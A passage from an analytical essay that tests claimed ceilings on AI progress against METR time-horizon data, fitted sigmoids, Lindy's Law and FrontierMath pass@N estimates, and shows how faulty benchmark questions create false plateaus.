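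Any limit would therefore have to come from letting the exponent vary and extending its downward bend beyond the data, as Weon and Je did to get 125 years. They fitted that bend at ages above the characteristic life. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and κ of 0.6, the corresponding task length, α, is 29 hours. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so the suite has almost no tasks in the range where the bend would be fitted.

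The method can still produce a limit if someone supplies the missing tail from a formula. For example, a log-logistic curve with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours roughly matches the published figures for Mythos Preview. Under Weon's formula, this curve has an exponent of 0.48 at 64 hours and 0.43 at 160 hours. Extending a straight line through those two values brings the modelled hazard to zero at about 309 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work. Weon and Je would call that length the maximum, although the modelled agent still completes a tenth of tasks that long and the original curve has no maximum. A quadratic through the same two values and a third, at 112 hours, gives no limit.

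Tasks long enough to test leading models are about as scarce as people over 110 are for demographers. Research funding can't produce more people over 110, since almost everyone dies earlier, but it can produce more long tasks by paying people to write them and experts to spend days on each. METR added more in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks far longer than the original's, along with more open-ended ones.

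### How task time relates to difficulty

More tasks alone would not settle the shape of the tail, because task time, unlike age, is a proxy. METR uses it to represent difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested how well it does so on the 228-task suite. They estimated each task's difficulty for AIs from which AIs solved it, then plotted that difficulty against the logarithm of human time.

METR's method assumes a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, in the same way for every AI, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. So a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one, and advancing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The bent line also did better than the straight one on unseen tasks, by all twelve measures.

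Most of the improvement came from AIs of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the straight and bent lines give nearly the same success curve, so the estimates for recent models hardly change. The bend makes it harder to compare κ between generations. Where difficulty is flat, success barely falls as tasks get longer, so a Weibull fit would give a low κ even if the agent had not changed.

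Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the nearly straight relation to continue for tasks longer than those in the suite. It could flatten again or steepen. The open-ended tasks in METR's November update suggest that it may well change. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also write in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

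A change in how quickly difficulty grows with task length could mislead someone looking for a ceiling. If difficulty rises steeply beyond a few days of human work, horizons would cluster around that length even while the systems kept improving. If difficulty levels off, a small improvement could extend the horizon from days to months.

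## A sigmoid fitted to the growth of AI time horizons

METR's best-known chart plots the 50% time horizon of each leading AI model against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon has grown exponentially, and METR first estimated that it doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve has no ceiling, but in February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a curve with a ceiling fits the data at least as well. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

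They used the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their curve has three constants: the ceiling, the early growth rate and the date of the inflection. They chose the values that minimized the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's horizons. The sigmoid's error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

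These errors must be in square minutes, because an error of 27 square hours would mean that the curve typically missed by more than five hours, which is longer than any horizon in the data. The square roots give a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and about 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the sigmoid, because METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes. They acknowledge that this is unfair, and that they judged both curves on the data used to fit them. By our calculation, an exponential fitted directly to the minutes has an error of only about 90, and it has one constant fewer than the sigmoid.

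### A ceiling of about three and a half hours

Ge and colleagues argue mainly from the date of the inflection, 6 June 2025, but that date also determines the ceiling, because a logistic curve inflects at half its asymptote. Two models in the data came out on either side of that date. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 1 hour 50 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. If the curve passed between these two values at the inflection, its ceiling is between 3.1 and 3.7 hours.

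A refit supports this. It holds the inflection at 6 June 2025 and has a ceiling of 205 minutes and an early growth rate of 0.8 per cent a day. Its mean squared error against the horizons METR had published for the 15 models is about 28, close to the reported 27, so the ceiling must be close to 3.4 hours. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was already two thirds of that.

The same refit shows how loosely the data hold the ceiling in place. One can impose a higher ceiling and let the other two constants adjust:

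| Ceiling | Inflection | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 hours | June 2025 | 5 minutes |
| 5 hours | October 2025 | 6 minutes |
| 10 hours | about June 2026 | 8 minutes |
| None (exponential) | None | 10 minutes |

METR could not measure horizons accurately enough to choose between these curves. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5, on the enlarged suite of January 2026, runs from 2 to 8 hours. A curve that passes within a few minutes of such estimates is fitting their noise as well as their trend. Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted inflections tend to fall close to the date of the forecast. This one does too, falling in the last six months of a record almost seven years long.

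### Minutes or doublings

METR had also fitted a sigmoid, with an inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues present their result as a correction, but the two fits probably disagree because they measure errors on different scales.

The 3.4-hour curve gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 18 seconds, but METR measured several minutes. It gives GPT-2 about a tenth of a millisecond, but the measured horizon was about two seconds. These errors are large as ratios but small in absolute terms, at about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 seconds for GPT-2, and squaring them makes them even smaller relative to large errors. The models from before 2024 therefore have almost no effect on the fit. It depends on the last half-dozen models, whose horizons rose at a fairly steady pace in raw minutes, much like the middle of a sigmoid.

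A fit to logarithms measures errors as ratios, so it has to account for all 15 models. It also makes a sigmoid much easier to rule out. At its inflection, a logistic curve is at half the level that its early exponential growth would have produced. On METR's chart, a model released at the inflection would sit one doubling below the straight line through the early models. METR's points showed no such shortfall, and since 2024 they had tended to rise faster than that line. A sigmoid can match these points only if it bends well after the last one, which puts its ceiling far above the data.

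Neither minutes nor doublings are a correct scale in themselves. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, argues that nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" may reflect the measure more than the ability. One argument against minutes is that an extra hour is a huge gain for a model with a two-minute horizon and a trivial one for a model with a two-week horizon. Doublings are also imperfect, since Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in task difficulty below 30 minutes, but all the models that shaped the sigmoid's upper half had longer horizons than that.

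Measurement error is a more practical reason to prefer logarithms. METR's uncertainty about a horizon is roughly proportional to the horizon, about a factor of two in either direction for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Least squares in minutes assumes that a 10-minute error is equally likely for both. If METR's estimates of human working time were all off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the ceiling could be anywhere between about 1.5 and 8 hours. The doubling time is much less sensitive, and changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of that analysis. However, METR may have hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

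### A second curve for reasoning

Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone are not enough to choose between a plateau and continued exponential growth, so they offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their account, AI models first improved because developers trained larger models on more data, but gains from this approach shrank as it became too expensive. Developers then began training models to reason through a problem in writing before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. This kept overall growth going, but Ge and colleagues predict that its gains will shrink too.

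Their formula multiplies the two:

h(d) = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here h is the horizon of a model released at date d, b is its base ability, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r are logistic curves, and r applies only to reasoning models. When fitted to METR's data, the base curve inflects on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026, four months after the preprint appeared. The paper's two statistical models differ by a year on when growth starts to slow. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens afterwards.

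Ge and colleagues have a good idea in suggesting that successive technologies can produce a smooth trend, but their proof of it is less helpful to their case. They multiply k logistic curves of equal steepness with evenly spaced inflections. Before the first inflection every curve is growing, so the product grows like e^(kx). Each curve that levels off lowers the growth rate by one, so the product then grows roughly like e^((k−1)x), then e^((k−2)x), until the last curve flattens and growth stops. The doubling time therefore gets steadily longer, whereas METR's had got shorter. The formula fitted to the data can accommodate a shorter doubling time because reasoning enters it abruptly in 2024, but the theorem does not cover that case.

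Ge and colleagues also replaced the two logistic curves with exponentials, and the mean squared error rose from 204 to 2,875. They take this to suggest that sigmoid growth is more plausible within their model. But if γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version becomes a single exponential like METR's, which had an error of only 340. If the exponential version had been fitted to minimize this error, it would have done at least as well as its own special case. Ge and colleagues instead fitted both versions to the success or failure of individual task attempts and afterwards scored them on horizons in minutes, so the error of 2,875 is poor evidence about the shape of growth.

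The plateau is an assumption. Ge and colleagues write that "unless significant breakthroughs happen, progress will plateau", and they leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is likely. This condition makes the forecast hard to test, because a defender can credit any further growth to a breakthrough. Pearl and Reed attached a similar condition to their limit for the United States.

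They said they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. They described their curves as an alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and called continued exponential improvement plausible. But the paper opens with a stronger claim, that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods. They also asked for forecasts to be compared using new data, which arrived quickly.

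### The models that came next

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, five days after the newest model in the fit. METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. The estimate was public by mid-January 2026, when Cotra used it as the starting point for a forecast, but Opus 4.5 is not among the 15 models. The table compares the 3.4-hour curve with the horizons of this and later models:

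| Model | Curve at the time | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.0 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | 3.1 hours | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (in METR's November 2026 update) | 3.4 hours | about a working week |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 alone did not refute the 3.4-hour ceiling, because its confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said it would be surprised if the true figure were above 20 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is clearer evidence against the ceiling, because the lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours.

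The ceiling, however, came from METR's original 170 tasks, and the later figures came from larger suites. When METR introduced the 228-task suite at the end of January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2.3 to 3.6 hours, though the model had not changed. A model in the fit had thus passed the ceiling through remeasurement alone, before the preprint came out. If we raise the ceiling in the same proportion, it becomes about 5.3 hours, which is what METR then estimated for Opus 4.5 and the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6. On this more generous reading, the ceiling held for a few months, until Mythos Preview, whose interval starts at 8.5 hours.

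Cotra's account of Opus 4.6 includes evidence that does not depend on fitting a success curve. METR's data included 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. If the 50% horizon had a true ceiling of 3.4 hours, some successes on tasks this long would still be possible, but this many would be surprising.

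Kinniment and colleagues raised the figure again in an update published for METR on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the leading models' horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that horizon is about twelve times the sigmoid's ceiling.

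The rate of growth is as informative as the level, because a logistic curve loses half its percentage growth rate by the inflection and most of the rest soon afterwards. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons* had earlier estimated from the January suite. The two estimates show no sign of slowing, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. *METR Time Horizons* did expect slower growth in 2026 or 2027, which could still happen. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and they cannot keep doing so once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budget.

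METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 3.6 hours in August 2025 would have given about 17 hours by November 2026. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. After Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, her first forecast was too low and her second looks too high, at least on tasks that METR has been able to measure.

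### How long an unexplained trend lasts

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave the Pennsylvania paper first place in a mock hall of fame of misidentified sigmoids. The other entries were United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates about to level off, and yearly forecasts that solar power installations would level off, though they kept growing. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but thinks it is a mistake to assume that it ends at about the time someone analyses it.

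Examples chosen because the forecasts failed cannot show how often such forecasts fail. Alexander also describes a real plateau. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Ge and colleagues describe AI in a similar way. Alexander would prefer to forecast such a plateau from its causes, as an engineer might forecast the limits of an engine.

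He proposes Lindy's Law as a fallback for trends whose causes nobody understands, which means expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which gives another seven years from 2026 and a 22 per cent chance that the trend ends within two years.

The arithmetic is right. Suppose that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction already past, f, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After seven years the total life is 7/f. The trend ends within two more years if 7/f is less than 9, which requires f to be above 7/9, and the chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or 22 per cent. The general formula for the chance that a trend of age T lasts at least s more years is

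P = T / (T + s)

Setting s equal to T gives one half, so seven years is the median. Alexander also calls it the average, but this distribution has no finite average because very long lives are too common. The rule is also extremely imprecise, with a 90 per cent interval of about four months to 133 years for the remaining life of a seven-year-old trend.

The result depends on the choice of T and on the assumption that we observe the trend at a random moment. People tend to ask whether a trend is ending when something makes them suspect it, which is not a random time. Alexander's version of the rule counts T from when the trend last changed shape, and METR's horizons arguably changed shape in 2024, when growth sped up. T would then be two years, and the chance of another change within two years would be 50 per cent. The rule gives no way to decide which starting date is right, and the next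 change could also be a further acceleration.

The mortality record provides one test of Lindy's Law. When Oeppen and Vaupel published their line in 2002, record life expectancy had followed it for about 160 years. Under Lindy's Law, the chance of a change within 25 years was about 14 per cent, and the pace did slow within that time. One such event does not refute the law, but it is a reminder that a long run is only weak evidence that a trend will continue.

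Alexander's argument works best as a demand that anyone who announces a ceiling either model the causes or explain why the trend should stop sooner than we would expect if we knew nothing about them. Ge and colleagues sketched a cause, the exhaustion of reasoning gains, but their only evidence for its timing was the curve.

### Horizons on real work

The day after METR's update, the writer Ramez Naam challenged the exponential on different grounds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam (2026) argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that horizons on real research work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter and grow more slowly. He does not say that benchmark horizons have levelled off.

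Naam compares the companies' data with METR-style horizons at 80% success, which he estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. For the same models, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the index implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

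The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation and looks high. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a success curve shaped like those of earlier leading agents, with κ between 0.6 and 0.9, its 80% horizon is between 6 and 11 hours. The gap to OpenAI's 12 minutes would then be 30-fold to 57-fold, which is much smaller than 133-fold but still very large.

Some of what remains may come from tasks that no agent could complete, because the instructions are wrong or the agent lacks access to something it needs. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he received. They shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If 15 per cent of real tasks are impossible, whatever their length, an agent must complete 94 per cent of the possible ones to succeed at 80 per cent overall. With κ at 0.6, this shortens its 80% horizon almost ninefold, while its 50% horizon falls by only about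 a third. If more than 20 per cent of tasks are impossible, there is no 80% horizon.

Even so, other evidence supports the same conclusion as Naam's. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, gave six leading models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

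Both kinds of horizon can grow exponentially despite a large gap in level, since the gap only shifts the line on a logarithmic chart. Naam's claim about growth is more relevant to a ceiling. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain this, because it would shorten the horizon by about the same factor every month. A change in the work might explain it, since employees who see a model improve are likely to give it harder jobs, which would hold down its measured success. Four months is also a short period, little more than one doubling at METR's pace.

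Independent evidence also suggests that progress is uneven. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily in these fields because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warned that capabilities in other kinds of work may not have accelerated similarly. In METR's November update, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

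Slower progress on hard-to-check tasks doesn't necessarily mean that progress has stopped. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though they still haven't produced a useful result. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, and without a trend no one can fit an exponential or a sigmoid.

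## An estimated cap on FrontierMath, and caps set by faulty test questions

Unlike a time horizon, a percentage score has a fixed maximum. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated a lower cap for FrontierMath, its own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It concluded that the AI models of that month would solve less than 70 per cent of the problems, however often anyone ran them. Eleven months later the best score was 94 per cent. Epoch AI had meanwhile found errors in 42 per cent of the problems, so whether later scores exceeded the cap depended on the test as well as on the models.

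*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which more than 60 mathematicians helped to create. At the time, no leading model could solve more than 2 per cent of it. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or other complicated mathematical objects that a computer can check, which keeps the chance of guessing one correctly below 1 per cent. By 2025 the benchmark had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, ten of them public, and another 50 at research level in Tier 4.

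### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

Pass@N is the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. It is higher than the score on a single attempt, because a model that misses a problem once may solve it on another try. People benefit from extra attempts too. When Epoch AI had eight teams of strong students and experts compete on 23 FrontierMath problems, the average team solved 19 per cent, but the eight teams together solved 35 per cent.

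Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) applies this measure to OpenAI's GPT-5, which attempted the 290 private problems of Tiers 1 to 3 in 32 separate runs:

| Runs (N) | Problems solved at least once | Pass@N | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
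| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of runs raised GPT-5's pass@N by about one point less than the doubling before. If that continues, going from 32 to 64 runs would add half a point and later doublings would add nothing, which gives a cap of about 47 per cent. Epoch AI allowed for slightly more gain from later doublings and rounded its estimate to below 50 per cent. Earlier evidence had suggested that pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, so that every doubling adds the same amount. At 5.4 points per doubling, GPT-5 would have solved every problem after about 9,000 runs.

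The result depends on how the gains shrink. On average, each gain in the table is 73 per cent of the previous one. If the gains keep shrinking by that proportion, rather than by one point, they add four more points in total and the cap is 50 per cent.

Epoch AI also noted that it could not exclude very slow growth without any limit. For example, the gains after the fifth doubling could be 1.5 × 5/6, then 1.5 × 5/7, and so on. The sum of such gains is infinite, so pass@N would eventually exceed any cap below 100 per cent. But reaching even 70 per cent would take more than a hundred further doublings, which nobody could ever run.

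A more practical worry is that GPT-5 may be able to solve many problems, but only very rarely. The share of problems still unsolved after N runs is a survival function, with runs in place of age. Its hazard falls because the easy problems drop out first, much as a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard for AI agents. A cap below 100 per cent means that some problems have a hazard of exactly zero, and no finite number of runs can show whether a hazard is zero or just very small. In Epoch AI's example, a problem has ten steps and GPT-5 gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

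As a check, Epoch AI drew ten unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. GPT-5 therefore probably couldn't solve many of the remaining problems once in a hundred tries, but the check is weak evidence about rarer successes. Even if all ten had been ten-step problems like the one in the example, all 1,000 attempts would have had a 38 per cent chance of failing. If half of the 156 problems that GPT-5 never solved are of this kind, another thousand runs would solve about 49 of them and raise pass@N to about 63 per cent. The cap of 50 per cent is therefore convincing for a few hundred runs at most.

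### From one model to all of them

Epoch AI then combined these 32 runs with 95 others collected from various models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 per cent. The models mostly solved the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group of runs had solved. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system, solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only system that could search the web.

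Getting from 57 per cent to the all-in cap took more guesswork. ChatGPT Agent rose from 27 per cent in one run to 49 per cent in sixteen, and its gains also shrank by about one point per doubling, from 6.9 to 4.0. If they kept shrinking at that rate, further doublings would add 3, 2 and 1 points, or six in all. With up to one more point from GPT-5, the total was 64 per cent. Epoch AI had no comparable curve for the other models, so it assumed that more runs of them would add as much as more runs of ChatGPT Agent, which brought the total to 70. It counted all these gains separately, although the models would probably have solved many of the same problems, so 70 per cent is a fairly generous estimate, provided that the curves flatten as expected.

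It also set aside 10 per cent of the problems as possibly faulty, which left about 20 per cent that were sound but out of reach.

The claim applied only to the models of October 2025, as the title makes clear. In the same article, Epoch AI said it expected new models to reach 70 per cent in a single run in the first half of 2026, and that its results made this more believable. If training could make models reliable on the problems that some model had already solved once, they would be most of the way to 70 per cent.

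### Scores after October 2025

The best score on Tiers 1 to 3 at the end of 2025 was 40.7 per cent, against a median forecast of 40 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from early 2026, scored 50 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June 2026 Epoch AI released version 2 of the benchmark, with corrected problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 87 per cent on it, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The 94 per cent for September comes from Todd's review of forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The review includes Todd's own earlier forecasts of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030.

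Tier 4 scores rose even faster, from the 13 per cent that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports for GPT-5 Pro:

| Date | Best score, Tiers 1–3 | Best score, Tier 4 | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 29% | 13% | 1 |
| Early 2026 | 50% | 38% | 1 |
| June 2026 | about 87% | about 88% | 2 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 98% | 2 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the last Tier 4 figure, 97.6 per cent, and calls the tier saturated. That score matches 40 of the 41 private problems left in version 2. henry (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, that GPT-6 Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved.

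OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI withholds some problems and solutions from OpenAI. On Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42 per cent on the withheld set and 52 per cent on the rest. On Tier 4, it scored 55 per cent on the withheld set and 25 per cent on the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Fable 5, made by a rival company without this access, solved 36 of the 41 Tier 4 problems, so access cannot explain most of the rise.

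These scores do not refute the cap, which applied only to the models of October 2025. To refute it, someone would have to run those models many more times on the same questions and get past 70 per cent. Those models led the field for only a few months before developers released better ones, and the cap then ceased to apply to the best available AI.

Epoch AI had suggested interpreting later gains on the 165 problems that some model had already solved as better reliability, and gains on the rest as new ability. A score of 94 per cent is about 268 of the 285 private problems in version 2, so it includes at least 100 problems that no model had solved as of October 2025. But Epoch AI had since corrected 123 problems, and those corrections could in principle account for all of the new solutions. We therefore cannot tell from the total score how much of the gain came from better models and how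 much from corrected questions.

### Errors in 42 per cent of the problems

Estimates of the share of faulty problems rose steeply as reviewers looked more closely. At the launch in 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of problems and regarded its allowance of 10 per cent as cautious. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, is 42 per cent. In Tiers 1 to 3 alone, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed 5, a total of 43 per cent.

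Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records examples of faulty questions from January 2026. One public problem was printed with an error, and several models had correctly solved it as printed. In a Tier 4 problem, the grading program was faulty. After Epoch AI repaired it, GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 received credit for answers they had already given.

Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35 per cent on Tier 4 before the full correction and 72.5 per cent after it. Faults had affected 19 of the tier's 50 problems. If GPT-5.5 had failed all the faulty problems and did equally well on the rest after correction, its score should have risen to about 57 per cent. The remaining difference may come from different test settings or from chance, since each problem is worth more than two points.

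The audit also changes what the cap means. If 43 per cent of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were faulty, about 166 were sound. By October 2025, the combined runs had solved 165 problems. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, models had already solved nearly every sound one, and no model could have scored above 57 per cent on the old test. The estimated cap of 70 per cent would then have been too high, and no sound problems would have been out of reach.

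That is an extreme reading. A mistake in a problem need not make it unsolvable, and a model can match a wrong answer by making the same mistake as the problem's author. The near-equality of 165 and 166 may also be a coincidence. But the estimate that 20 per cent of the problems were beyond the models of the time came from subtracting a 70 per cent cap and a 10 per cent allowance for errors from 100 per cent. If the error rate is 43 per cent, the same subtraction leaves no problems in that category.

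### A fitted asymptote with 5 per cent of the questions faulty

Smaller error rates are common. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was a standard test of language models in the early 2020s. Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that about 6.5 per cent of the exam's questions contained an error.

Suppose that 5 per cent of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer key and that every model fails them. On the sound questions, models improve along a logistic curve towards 100 per cent:

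p(t) = 100 / (1 + e^(−kt))

The published score is 95 per cent of p(t), which is

y(t) = 95 / (1 + e^(−kt))

This is also a logistic curve, with the same growth rate and inflection point but an asymptote of 95. A forecaster who fits it to enough accurate data gets an excellent fit and a ceiling of 95 per cent. The models are on course to master all the sound questions, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this ceiling that AI will never master the hardest twentieth of the test.

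The next table follows a model family that keeps halving its failure rate on sound questions:

| Failure rate on sound questions | Score without faults | Score with 5% faulty | Score with 43% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 57% | 34% |
| 20% | 80% | 76% | 46% |
| 10% | 90% | 86% | 51% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 54% |
| 2.5% | 98% | 93% | 56% |
| 1.25% | 99% | 94% | 56% |

The last halving adds about one point when 5 per cent of the questions are faulty, and less than one point when 43 per cent are. In the second case, the scores seem to have stopped rising at a little over 50 per cent.

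Fixing the asymptote at 100 still leaves an error, because the predicted dates are then too early. On the test with 5 per cent faulty questions, a model must solve 94.7 per cent of the sound ones to score 90 per cent. Reaching that score takes about a third longer after the inflection point than a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100 would expect, and scores never reach 95 per cent.

If 5 per cent of a test's questions are faulty, this matters to a forecaster only once scores are near the ceiling. At the midpoint of the curve, Modis's rule allows an error of up to 20 per cent in the fitted ceiling, so a forecaster could not tell a ceiling of 95 from one of 100. A forecaster who wants to know whether a late plateau reflects a real limit on the models' ability would learn more by checking the questions that all the models fail than by refining the curve.

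### Faulty tests in programming benchmarks

OpenAI ran such a check on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems and filtered out faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and asks whether the cause was the models or the problems.

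The auditors examined 138 problems that an older OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

Those 82 problems are 16 per cent of the full set. If they were impossible and all the others were sound, the ceiling was about 84 per cent, three points above the best score. A sigmoid that levelled off there would have described a real ceiling, but one set by the tests.

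Models could also get past this ceiling without becoming better programmers. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, a test required a parameter that the problem didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

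OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. After a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the share of broken tasks at about 30 per cent and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 70 per cent, so the best model must have passed at least a third of them. Subtracting the error rate from 100 can therefore give the wrong ceiling. Some broken tasks were too easy because their tests accepted incomplete solutions, a fault that human reviewers reported in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks.

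If the models of October 2025 also got credit for a third of FrontierMath's faulty problems, about 41 of their 165 solutions were to faulty problems. About 42 sound problems, or 14 per cent of the test, would then have remained unsolved. The models probably got credit for fewer faulty problems than that, because FrontierMath requires an exact answer, which makes undeserved passes less likely than a weak software test does. On either assumption, the sound problems out of reach made up less of the test than the 20 per cent Epoch AI estimated.

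### Scales without a top

Even on a perfect test, percentages distort progress. Todd says his forecasts were low partly because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can be as large an improvement as one from 10 to 20, rather than one from 10 to 12. Percentages also understate progress near the top of the scale, where a model that goes from 98 to 99 per cent has halved its failures.

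Trackers can avoid the fixed top by estimating an ability that lies behind the scores. The usual formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

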